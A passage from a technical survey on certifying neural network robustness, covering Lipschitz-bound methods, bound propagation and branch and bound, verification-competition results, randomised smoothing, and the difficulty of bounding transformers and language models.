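LipSDP needs a lot of computation because its matrix has a row for every input and every hidden unit. For a single hidden layer of 500 units, LipSDP-Neuron took about 5 seconds, and for 3,000 units it took 12 minutes. Fazlyab and colleagues handled deeper networks by cutting them into blocks of five layers, bounding each block and multiplying the bounds. They bounded a network with 500 layers of 100 units this way in about 12 minutes, but each cut brings back the loss from misaligned layers. Ul Abdeen and colleagues prove that if every layer is its own block, the result is the product of the spectral norms. *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) points out that cutting also doesn't help with wide layers.

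Xu and Sivaranjani break up the matrix condition without cutting the network. They show that it holds exactly when a sequence of layer-sized conditions holds, each depending on the one before. Their method, ECLipsE, works forward through the network and chooses the condition's weights for each layer by solving a small semidefinite program. Because it never revises earlier choices, it may miss the best overall combination. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses one weight per layer, computed from a formula. For n hidden layers of m units, they report that the computation is proportional to n⁴m⁴ for LipSDP, nm⁴ for ECLipsE, and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast.

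On randomly generated networks with 80 units per layer, LipSDP-Neuron did not finish within 15 minutes at 30 layers, and LipSDP-Layer did not finish at 50 layers. ECLipsE-Fast took 15.6 seconds for 50 layers of 1,000 units. ECLipsE exceeded a 30-minute limit on 50-layer networks once the layers reached 300 units. The table compares the methods and gives each one's bound for the pair of layers whose true constant is 3.

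| Method | Largest network reported | Time | Bound for the pair (true value 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms, Gram iteration in float64 (Murray) | 5 layers of 1,024 units | 192 s | 9 |
| LipSDP-Layer, uncut (Fazlyab and colleagues) | 1 layer of 3,000 units | 473 s | 5 |
| LipSDP-Neuron, uncut (Fazlyab and colleagues) | 1 layer of 3,000 units | 735 s | 3 |
| LipSDP-Neuron, cut into blocks (Fazlyab and colleagues) | 500 layers of 100 units | 708 s | not applicable |
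| ECLipsE-Fast (Xu and Sivaranjani) | 50 layers of 1,000 units | 15.6 s | 6.5 |
| ECLipsE (Xu and Sivaranjani) | 100 layers of up to 160 units | under 30 min | 3 |

The times were measured on different computers, so only large differences are meaningful. The largest networks used to test ECLipsE also had random weights, so they may behave differently from trained networks. Xu and Sivaranjani's trained networks were small digit classifiers with three layers of 100 to 400 units. On these, all the semidefinite methods gave very similar bounds, so ECLipsE-Fast was faster with little loss of tightness. Its advantage over the plain product grew with depth in the random networks.

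Another approach turns LipSDP into an eigenvalue problem, which suits the software used to train networks. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) explains that this reformulation keeps LipSDP's optimal bound, but in practice a program may stop well short of it. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests on 50-layer networks, an eigenvalue method called LipDiff, running on two large graphics processors, returned bounds 10⁴ to 10⁶ times worse than the plain product. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) extends LipSDP to activation functions that act on groups of values instead of one value at a time.

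These methods still scale much worse than multiplying norms, according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025). Murray notes that Lipschitz certification has reached billion-parameter models, but only for networks designed to be certified. A numerical solver satisfies the matrix condition only to within a small tolerance, so a strict certificate needs a separate check of the final matrix that accounts for rounding error. ECLipsE-Fast ends by computing the largest singular value of a matrix, where an estimate from below would also be unsound.

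### Local Lipschitz constants

A local Lipschitz constant applies only within a chosen region, such as a ball around one input. It can be much smaller than the global constant because many ReLU units never switch within the region.

The usual calculation bounds the Jacobian, the matrix that gives the rate at which each output changes with each input. For a ReLU network the Jacobian is a product of the weight matrices with a diagonal matrix D between each pair, containing 1 for every unit that is on and 0 for every unit that is off:

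J = Wₙ · Dₙ₋₁ · Wₙ₋₁ · … · D₁ · W₁

The certifier first uses bound propagation to compute a range for each unit's input over the region. If the range is entirely positive, the unit's entry in D is 1, and if it is entirely negative, the entry is 0. If the range includes zero, the certifier allows any value from 0 to 1. It then computes an upper bound on the norm of J over all the allowed values. ReLU has no single slope at zero, so the formal proofs use the Clarke Jacobian, a generalised Jacobian that includes the slopes on both sides.

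In the example network at (0, 1), the second unit's input is −1, and moving by r changes it by at most √2 · r, so the unit stays off at any distance below 0.71. Dividing the margin of 1 by the local constant of √2 also gives 0.71, so the budget equals the true distance. The global constant gave a budget of 0.5.

At (0.2, 1) a local constant helps less. The second unit's input is −0.8, so the unit can switch on at a distance of 0.57. Any larger ball includes points where the margin changes at a rate of 2, so the budget is still 0.6. Splitting the ball by distance gives a budget of 0.77, closer to the true 0.85. The margin falls by at most 0.8 over the first 0.57, at a rate of √2, and the remaining 0.4 allows another 0.2 of distance at a rate of 2. Even when the local constant doesn't increase the budget, it leaves more margin for other disturbances, such as rounding and changes to the weights.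 At a radius of 0.5, it leaves a margin of 0.49, compared with 0.2 for the global constant.

*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) treats the calculation of the Jacobian as a network and propagates bounds through it, for disturbances measured in the l∞ norm. An earlier method, RecurJac, is a special case with looser bounds. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, report that the 2022 method, combined with splitting the region into smaller cases, gives bounds nearly as tight as those from exact optimisation, which is much slower. Their own experiments on local constants and certified robustness include a convolutional network with 17 million parameters, although the programs occasionally ran out of memory. They also describe CLEVER, which samples gradients at random points and extrapolates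 to estimate the largest. Like power iteration, CLEVER may give an estimate that is too low, so it cannot support a certificate.

Semidefinite methods can also use local information. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) replaces ReLU's general slope range of 0 to 1 with the narrower range that each unit can have in the region. The most accurate of its three versions solves small semidefinite programs, the second uses fewer variables, and the third uses only formulas but sometimes has to widen the slope ranges for the formulas to work.

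How much a local method gains depends on the radius. Around almost any input, no unit switches within a small enough ball, so the network is linear there and its local Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of one matrix. As the ball grows, more units have pre-activation ranges that include zero, and *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) warns that bound propagation becomes uninformative over large regions.

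Local constants also have to be recomputed for every input. Murray uses global constants because a program computes them once per network and can then certify each input in milliseconds. For a test set of 10,000 images, computing local constants at one second per image would add nearly three hours. An engineer can reduce this time by running the global check first and computing local constants only for the inputs that fail it.

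## Bounding the outputs for one input at a time

Local Lipschitz constants must be computed separately for each input. A certifier that works one input at a time can also bound the scores directly. Bound propagation computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds, layer by layer, on every value in the network for all inputs in a region. If the lower bound on every margin is positive, the network gives the same answer throughout the region. The region is usually a box, so the radii below are l∞ radii until the discussion of randomised smoothing.

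### Interval propagation

The simplest method stores one range per value. To find the lowest possible output of a dense layer, the certifier takes the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight. The highest output uses the opposite ends. ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with zero. The whole method takes a small multiple of the computation needed to run the network once.

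Interval propagation ignores how values depend on each other. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, illustrate this with the same matrix W1 as the example network. If both inputs range over [−1, 1], then y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂ each range over [−2, 2]. If the next layer adds them, interval propagation gives [−4, 4]. But y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, which stays within [−2, 2]. The sum could reach 4 only if y₁ and y₂ were both 2 at the same input, but y₁ is 2 only at (1, 1) and y₂ is 2 only at (1, −1).

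The error grows with depth. If ten layers in a row multiply by W1, with no ReLU between them, the outputs stay within [−32, 32], while interval propagation gives [−1024, 1024].

### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of the dependence by bounding each output with a linear function of the network's input. It works in four steps:

1. Find a range [l, u] for the input of every ReLU unit, either by interval propagation or, more tightly, by applying CROWN itself to that unit.
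2. If the range is entirely positive, treat ReLU as the identity, and if it is entirely negative, as zero. If it includes zero, the unit is unstable, and CROWN encloses ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line runs from zero at l to u at u, with slope u/(u − l). The lower line passes through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1.
3. Write the margin in terms of the last layer and substitute backwards, replacing each unstable ReLU with whichever line keeps the result a valid lower bound, until only the network's inputs remain.
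4. Minimise this linear function over the box. The minimum is its value at the centre minus the radius times the sum of the absolute coefficients.

For y₁ + y₂ above, substitution gives 2x₁ and therefore the exact range [−2, 2].

At (1, 0.5) in the example network, a radius of 0.45 lets the second unit's input range over [−0.4, 1.4]. The unit is therefore unstable, and its upper line has slope 1.4/1.8, or about 0.78. The first unit is always on, so its output equals its input. Substituting that input and the upper line into the margin gives a lower bound of 0.22x₁ + 1.78x₂ − 0.31, whose minimum over the box is −0.1. CROWN therefore can't certify this radius, although the true distance to a tie is 0.5. It certifies any radius below about 0.417.

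| Method | Lower bound on the margin at radius 0.3 | At radius 0.45 | Largest radius certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0.25 |
| Global Lipschitz constant, converted from l2 | 0.15 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| CROWN | 0.35 | −0.1 | 0.417 |
| CROWN with branching | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Interval propagation does worse here than the global Lipschitz constant, even though it looks only at the neighbourhood of one input.

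### Optimising the slopes

Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line, but the choice affects how tight the final bound is. A common rule is to use 1 if the unit's range extends further above zero than below it, and 0 otherwise. Choosing each unit's slope separately in this way can give poor slopes when several units depend on the same input.

For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals the absolute value of x, so its true minimum for x between −1 and 2 is 0. The rule gives the first unit a slope of 1 and the second a slope of 0, so the lower bound is x, which has a minimum of −1. If both slopes are 0.5, the two lines are 0.5x and −0.5x, which sum to 0, so the bound is exactly 0.

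Alpha-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the lower bound, using the same software that trains networks. The bound is sound wherever the ascent stops, because every slope used along the way is valid. Alpha-CROWN doesn't improve the bound for the example network at (1, 0.5), because the margin there depends on the second unit's upper line, which has no free slope.

### Branch and bound

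To close the remaining gap, a certifier can split the problem into cases. At radius 0.45 the example network has one unstable unit, which gives two:

- If the second unit is on, the margin is 2x₂, which is at least 0.1 in the box.
- If it is off, the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.6.

Both are positive, so the network is robust at this radius. The same two cases prove robustness at every radius up to the true distance of 0.5.

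In a larger network, branch and bound chooses an unstable unit, splits on it, and computes new bounds for both halves. It drops each subproblem it proves and splits the others again. Once every unit in a subproblem is fixed, the network is linear there, so the certifier can either prove the property or find a violating input. This makes the method complete in exact arithmetic, but k unstable units can produce up to 2ᵏ subproblems, which is more than 10¹⁸ for 60 units.

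Each subproblem should also use the condition that defines it. In the absolute-value example with slopes of 1 and 0, splitting on whether x is at least 0 creates a branch where x ≥ 0. The lower bound there is still x, and minimising it over the original range from −1 to 2 still gives −1. Beta-CROWN subtracts β · x from this bound, where β is a non-negative number that it optimises. Since x is never negative in this branch, the subtraction never raises the function there, so the bound remains valid. With β = 1 the function becomes zero everywhere, and its minimum rises from −1 to 0. In one dimension a certifier could shorten the range instead, but a condition on a hidden unit usually cuts diagonally through the input box.

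Earlier methods solved a linear program for each subproblem. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain, beta-CROWN needs only matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can bound thousands of subproblems at once. The combined tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, has won the annual verification competition every year since 2021. Its developers have added cutting planes, which are extra constraints learned from finished branches. Clip-and-Verify, added in 2025, discards parts of a subproblem that are already proved and tightens the ranges of the hidden units. The developers say in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that Clip-and-Verify can more than halve the problem size and total running time in proofs that a neural controller is stable.

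If a network has only a few inputs, splitting the input box can also tighten the bounds. In the y₁ + y₂ example, cutting each input's range in half gives four boxes, and interval propagation over all four gives [−3, 3] instead of [−4, 4]. Ten pieces per input give [−2.2, 2.2] but require 100 boxes. For a digit image with 784 pixels, even one cut per pixel would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

Other tools vary parts of this general plan. PyRAT and CORA use zonotopes, which represent each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns. This preserves some of the dependence between values that intervals lose. NeuralSAT borrows from logic solvers and records combinations of on and off units that it has found impossible, so it never explores them again.

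### How hard the problem is

Complete verification must decide whether the region contains an input that violates the property. This problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks and properties made of linear inequalities. It is in NP because a proposed violation can be checked quickly by running the network. It is NP-hard because 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem of satisfying a logical formula, can be rewritten as a verification task.

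One of the competition's benchmarks, described by Ladner and colleagues, does this rewriting by turning random 3-SAT formulas of up to 100 variables into networks with one hidden layer. Part of the network evaluates the formula, and the rest rejects any input with values other than zero and one. A violating input exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also quickly decide whether any formula has a solution.

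Nobody knows whether such a verifier can exist, because P versus NP is open. Many lower bounds on running time relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow discussed in *The Exponential Time Refutation* on the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Any lower bound on verification time that relied on it is therefore no longer supported. The NP-completeness result still holds because it did not depend on the hypothesis.

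The refutation does not by itself give engineers a faster verifier. An algorithm can run in less than exponential time and still be far too slow, and translating a verification task into 3-SAT could make it much larger. In practice, the difficulty depends less on the worst case than on how many units are unstable. The ReluSplitter benchmark shows this by rewriting a network as an equivalent one with more unstable units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

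### What current tools solve

The 2026 competition's regular track had 3,373 tasks. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 3,164 (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding agent, mostly running Claude Opus 4.8. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, searched for counterexamples and then tried CROWN and alpha-CROWN without branching. It solved 1,551 tasks but proved only 544 properties, so the stronger tools' advantage was largest in proofs.

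The table gives alpha-beta-CROWN's results on a selection of benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Synthetic two-input networks (TLL) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Dense image classifiers (CORA) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
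| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| ImageNet classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

A tool can solve a task by finding a counterexample instead of a proof, and every solved task on the traffic-sign networks was solved this way. The percentages also do not estimate certified robust accuracy, because the organisers of each benchmark choose its tasks. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet sets, for example, leave out images that plain CROWN can certify.

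A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 properties tested on VGG16. Fifteen took less than 30 seconds each, and the other three took between 17 and 19 minutes. The properties ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image, so the result does not show that tools can routinely certify whole-image disturbances on a network of this size.

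The vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches. They have only two or three layers, classify about 60% of undisturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly, and are tested at a radius of just 1/255. Even so, alpha-beta-CROWN found proofs for only 123 of the 200 tasks and left the other 77 undecided within the limit of 100 seconds each. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, in about a second each. The figure of 123 is safer to rely on, because ACT gave wrong answers on two other benchmarks and this one had little chance of exposing a false proof. Its designers had removed images for which a strong attack found an adversarial example.

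Even networks trained for certification can defeat the best tools. The organisers ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 60,000 tasks from six such image classifiers, allowing 1,000 seconds for each, and 2,994 timed out. For two CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 2/255, the undecided cases are numerous enough to hide which network is more robust:

| Network | Accuracy on undisturbed images | Certified | Timed out | Possible range of robust accuracy |
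|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |

The wider network may be the more robust of the two, even though its certified figure is lower. The best tool in the competition solved 38 of the 60 tasks taken from these six classifiers, which deliberately included many that were slow or had timed out.

### Splitting the work across graphics processors

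Memory also limits bound propagation. A certifier must store the network's weights, the coefficient matrices that CROWN builds as it works backwards, and the slopes. Standard programs keep all of these on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques from the training of large models to divide the memory use between processors, and tested them on two processors with 48 GB each.

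Tensor parallelism splits both the weights and the coefficient matrices, so each processor does half of every multiplication. On a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 units, peak memory fell from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB per processor. However, the bounds are looser in deeper networks. CROWN needs a range for every hidden unit, and computing those ranges exactly would require constant communication between the processors, so the program uses interval propagation inside the split parts of the network instead.

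The effect on digit classifiers with 256 units per layer grew with depth. With two layers, the bounds matched those from a single processor to within 10⁻⁷. With four layers they were off by up to 5.6, and with six by up to 792, far more than any plausible margin. All the bounds were still sound, but the six-layer bounds would certify nothing.

Sharding instead stores half of every weight matrix on each processor. The program reassembles each full matrix just before using it and discards it afterwards. The arithmetic is the same as on one processor, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. Peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on dense networks with 4,096 or 8,192 units per layer. It did not fall on networks with 1,024 units or fewer, because communication used as much memory as sharding saved.

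Neither saving carries over to branch and bound, where the slopes use most of the memory. All the subproblems share one copy of the weights, but each needs its own slope for every unstable unit and for every output the certifier bounds. For a digit classifier with six layers, the weights take about 1.5 MB, while the slopes for a batch of 4,096 subproblems take about 1.5 GB. Sharding the weights raised peak memory slightly, from 1,537 MB to 1,541 MB per processor. For a large CIFAR-100 network, the weights take 95 MB and the slopes more than 4 GB.

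An engineer who runs out of memory during branch and bound should therefore reduce the number of subproblems in each batch. With batches of 512 instead of 4,096, the digit classifier needed only 212 MB, though each pass covers fewer subproblems. Vorobyov and Ilyushin propose splitting the slopes across processors next. They have not tested more than two processors and expect the benefit of sharding to level off with more, because the coefficient matrices are not split.

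### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing classifies an input by taking a vote over the network's predictions on many noisy copies of it, without analysing the network's layers. The noise is Gaussian, and the engineer chooses its standard deviation σ. The certificate covers an l2 ball around the input and applies to the new classifier defined by the vote, not to the original network.

Suppose a share p of all possible noisy copies vote for the winning class. Moving the input by r moves the whole cloud of noise by r. The votes fall fastest if the boundary of the winning class is flat and directly across the path of the move, and even then the share is still Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The share stays above one half, and the class keeps its majority, as long as

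r < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, give a slightly stronger formula that also uses the runner-up's share of the votes. It reduces to this one if all votes not for the winner go to the runner-up.

The example network predicts the first class wherever x₂ is positive, apart from a region too far from the input (1, 0.5) to matter. With σ = 0.25, this input lies two standard deviations from the boundary, so p is about 97.7%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2 and the certified radius is 0.5. This equals the true distance to the boundary because the boundary is flat here.

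#### The cap on the radius

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the certifier estimates it from a sample and uses a lower confidence bound. If the network assigns 97,725 of 100,000 noisy copies to the first class in the example, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is about 97.58%. The certified radius then falls from 0.5 to 0.493.

Sampling also limits the radius when the vote is unanimous. If the true share were p, the probability that all of n copies agreed would be pⁿ. The lower bound at 99.9% confidence is the value of p for which this probability is 0.001. For 100,000 copies,

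p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.999931, and Φ⁻¹(p) ≈ 3.81

So no input can receive a radius above about 3.8σ, however robust the classifier is. Increasing the number of copies from 10,000 to a million raises the cap only from 3.2σ to about 4.35σ. A larger σ raises the cap in proportion, but the network then has to classify noisier images and makes more mistakes.

#### Accuracy and cost

Smoothing works with any classifier, including networks far too large for branch and bound. Delattre and Cao report radii of up to about 3, compared with about 0.5 for Lipschitz methods. They also describe a method by Carlini and colleagues (2023) that needs no new training. An image-generating model removes the noise from each copy, and a vision transformer then classifies the cleaned copy. The two models together serve as the base classifier for the certificate.

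Carlini and colleagues reached 71% certified robust accuracy on ImageNet at an l2 radius of 0.5. Hu and colleagues' Lipschitz networks reached only 41.2%, even though they were certified at a much smaller radius of 36/255. Some of the gap may come from the choice of models.

This method takes a lot of computation. Delattre and Cao give 10,000 to 100,000 as the usual number of samples per input. If a processor can denoise and classify 1,000 copies per second, 100,000 copies take 100 seconds, and a test set of 10,000 images takes more than 11 days. A global Lipschitz certifier takes milliseconds per image once it has its constants.

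#### What the guarantee means

The 99.9% means that, for each input, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of drawing an unusually favourable sample and issuing a radius that is too large. Across 10,000 inputs, up to ten certificates could therefore be false on average, even if the program has no bugs.

The operator can reduce that risk by requiring more confidence in each certificate. To be 99.9% confident that all 10,000 hold, the operator can allow each one a failure probability of one in ten million. With 100,000 samples, this lowers the cap only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. The calculation assumes one attempt per input. If the operator reruns failed inputs until they pass, or lets an attacker do so, the chance of a false certificate rises with every attempt.

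The guarantee also does not cover the original network, so an operator who certifies the vote but deploys the network without noise to save time has no certificate. The deployed system has to add noise and count votes for every input.

Even then, the certificate describes an ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies, while the deployed system takes a finite sample. Near the edge of the certified ball, the winning class may have barely more than half of the votes, so a small sample can easily pick the wrong class. To handle this, the system usually runs a statistical test on the vote and declines to answer when the result is too close. An attacker who stays inside the radius may still be able to force a refusal, but has only a small, known chance of changing the answer.

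## Transformers and language models

The certifiers described so far rely on weights that stay fixed after training. Language models are transformers, whose central operation, attention, computes a second set of weights from each input, so bounding the stored matrices is not enough to bound the network.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, attention multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score. Softmax converts a token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and attention outputs the weighted average of the values for that token. A small dense network then processes each token separately. After the last block, the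 model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and another softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

### Why the layer product fails

Attention multiplies inputs by other inputs, so its sensitivity depends on how large they are. Suppose each token is a single number, the query, key and value matrices are all 1, and the tokens are 0, t and −t. The first token's scores are all zero, so its weights are 1/3 each and its output is 0. If the first token increases slightly, its weight on t grows, its weight on −t shrinks, and its output rises (1 + 2t²)/3 times as fast as the token itself. That rate is 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, so no Lipschitz constant covers every t. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that ordinary dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant in any lp norm.

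Layer normalisation, which most transformers apply before attention, causes a separate problem. It subtracts the mean from each token's vector, divides by √(variance + ε), and multiplies by a learned gain. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If a token's values are nearly equal, the division magnifies differences by up to 1/√ε, or about 316 for the common setting of 10⁻⁵. Brau and colleagues point out that there is no limit when ε = 0. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, has 12 blocks with two normalisations each, and multiplying those 24 factors alone gives 10⁶⁰. The same 1/√ε appears in a bound on the effect of fine-tuning in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026).

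Normalisation also helps because it keeps a vector's length within a fixed limit. If a model normalises before attention, the attention never receives inputs large enough to invalidate its bound. For a given text length and a positive ε, such a transformer has a finite Lipschitz constant, but multiplying the layers' constants gives a bound on it that is far too high to be useful.

Luo and colleagues add that the known bounds for attention grow with the length of the text. In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) measured the local constant on real text and found that it grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of tokens, compared with the square root on inputs built to be difficult. Going from 128 tokens to 2,048 would then double the constant on real text and quadruple it on the difficult inputs. Part of this growth comes from using the Euclidean norm over the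 whole text. If the radius instead limits the largest change to any one token, attention has a bound that does not depend on length.

### What can be bounded

Softmax itself does not amplify changes in the attention scores. If a token has weight s, raising its score increases its weight at a rate of s(1 − s), and the other weights together fall at the same rate. The total rate of change is 2s(1 − s), which is at most 1/2. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) extends this argument to every lp norm and proves that no smaller constant works. Many earlier papers had used 1, and one had claimed 1/4. Nair also randomly perturbed the attention scores of GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B, a newer model with 8 billion parameters. The weights changed by up to 0.4999 and 0.4995 times as much as the scores, so trained models come very close to the worst case, at least for some tokens.

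Elsewhere softmax is much less sensitive, and a local bound can use this. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, prove that the sensitivity of one attention head (one set of queries, keys and values) at a given input is at most

‖W_V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2 · ‖X‖² · ‖A‖ · m)

Here X holds the token vectors, P the attention weights, A the combined query and key matrices, and W_V the value matrix, and m is the largest sensitivity of softmax for any token. This sensitivity is 1/2 when two tokens share the attention equally, but below 0.03 when the weights are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. For the three tokens above with t = 10, the formula gives about 134, twice the true rate of 67.

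This bound was tighter than the earlier ones on a large image transformer and 5,000 photographs. However, it applies only at a single point, and a certificate for a ball needs the largest value anywhere in the ball. Yudin and colleagues used the formula to guide training, not to issue certificates.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) computes an upper bound, over a whole region of inputs, on any chosen linear function of an attention head's output, such as the head's direct contribution to the margin between two candidate next tokens. Ataei proves that finding the exact maximum is NP-hard even for two tokens if the query can vary within a box, and attributes the hardness to the product of query and key rather than to softmax. If the query is fixed, the maximum can be found exactly in polynomial time.

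For the general case, Ataei relaxes the problem into a convex one whose error shrinks with the square of the radius. The output's true range shrinks only in proportion to the radius, so the bound is proportionally more accurate at smaller radii. On all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the bound was tighter than those from CROWN and alpha-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. This gap may help explain why bound propagation struggles even with the tiny vision transformers in the verification competition. However, each certificate covers only one head and a disturbance to its input vectors, and nobody has yet chained these certificates through a whole language model.

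### Transformers trained under a bound

Another approach is to change the architecture so that the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is meaningful, and then limit the norms of the weight matrices during training. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues did this with a 145-million-parameter language model in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025). They removed layer normalisation and divided the attention scores by the dimension of the keys instead of its square root. Each of the 24 residual connections, which normally add a layer's output to its input, became an average of 23/24 of the input and 1/24 of the output. After every training step, they also reduced any weight matrix whose norm exceeded a cap.

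The method first computes how large the vectors can become at each layer, because attention is Lipschitz only over bounded inputs. It then uses these sizes to bound attention's Lipschitz constant, and combines the layers' constants to get the overall bound.

| Model | Cap on matrix norms | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | none | none | 39.4% |
| Tightest cap | 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
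| Looser cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Loosest cap | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

The last model also needed four times as much training text as the baseline. A much smaller model, with about 2 million parameters, did better. It was trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare's text and reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2.

To turn these bounds into budgets, we need the norm that Newhouse and colleagues use. They measure a vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared entry) and take the largest value over all tokens. Embeddings have a size of at most 1. The output is a vector of 50,257 scores, and a change of size δ in this vector can alter the difference between two scores by up to √(2 × 50,257) · δ, or about 317δ. The budget is therefore the margin divided by 317L. Take a margin of 5, which makes the top token about 150 times as probable as the runner-up:

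- With L = 10, the budget is 0.0016, less than 0.2% of the maximum size of an embedding.
- With L = 10²⁶⁴, it is about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁶⁶, far below the smallest positive number that the usual 32-bit format can store.

Treating the output layer separately for each pair of tokens, as Tobler and colleagues do for dense classifiers, would recover some of the factor of 317 but make no practical difference to the second budget.

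The figure of 10²⁶⁴ is an upper bound on the model's sensitivity, and it is probably extremely loose. With a cap of 16, the calculation allows each feed-forward layer (the dense network in a block) to enlarge the vectors about tenfold, so they could exceed 10¹² by the end of the network. The largest entry that Newhouse and colleagues saw in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160. The bound for attention grows with the square of the vectors' size, so overestimating that size tenfold makes the bound a hundred times larger. The model may well be fairly stable in practice, but this bound is too loose to prove it.

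Even the bound of 10 can't be used for certification until an engineer computes sound norms for the finished weights. The existing norms came from power iteration, and in practice the matrices exceeded their caps by around 10%.

It is still unclear whether a good language model could have a small Lipschitz constant. In *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) design transformers that are Lipschitz by construction and prove that these transformers can approximate any function in a Lipschitz-constrained class, regardless of the number of tokens. The theorem is encouraging about the architecture, but it doesn't show that next-token prediction belongs to such a class with a small constant. It may not, because a small change to the input, such as adding "not" to a question, should change the answer.

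For now, transformers lag well behind the attention-free image models that researchers have certified at large scale. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They considered Lipschitz transformers more useful for stable training than for certification.

### What a disturbance means for text

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and only those tokens have embeddings. A user therefore cannot type a word whose embedding is slightly different from that of "good", whereas a pixel can be made slightly brighter. Two embeddings of length 1 at right angles are about 1.41 apart, nearly 900 times the budget of 0.0016 computed above. A ball with a radius of 0.0016 around a text's embedding would probably contain no other text. Its certificate would be true, but the other vectors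 it covered would be ones that no user could produce by typing.

A larger ball may contain other words, but they may not be synonyms. A ball around a fixed-length sequence also doesn't cover inserting or deleting a word, which shifts every later token. Embedding balls make more sense when the disturbance is continuous, as with an image fed into a language model or rounding in the stored embeddings.

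For typed text, the engineer can instead list the allowed substitutions. If each of 20 words has five possible replacements, there are 6²⁰ versions of the sentence, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. If at most two words may change, there are only 4,851. A program can run the model on all 4,851, which gives a complete answer without computing bounds.

Ataei shows how to handle the full list exactly for a single attention head. The output is a weighted average, so it exceeds a trial value t if the sum of e^score × (value − t) over all tokens is positive. When the query is fixed, each term depends on only one token, so the program can choose the best replacement for each token separately. This takes 120 evaluations per trial value instead of 10¹⁵. The program then raises t until the largest possible sum falls to zero, and repeats the search for each possible query. For text, this works only in the first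 block, because in later blocks every vector depends on several words and the program can no longer choose the replacements separately.

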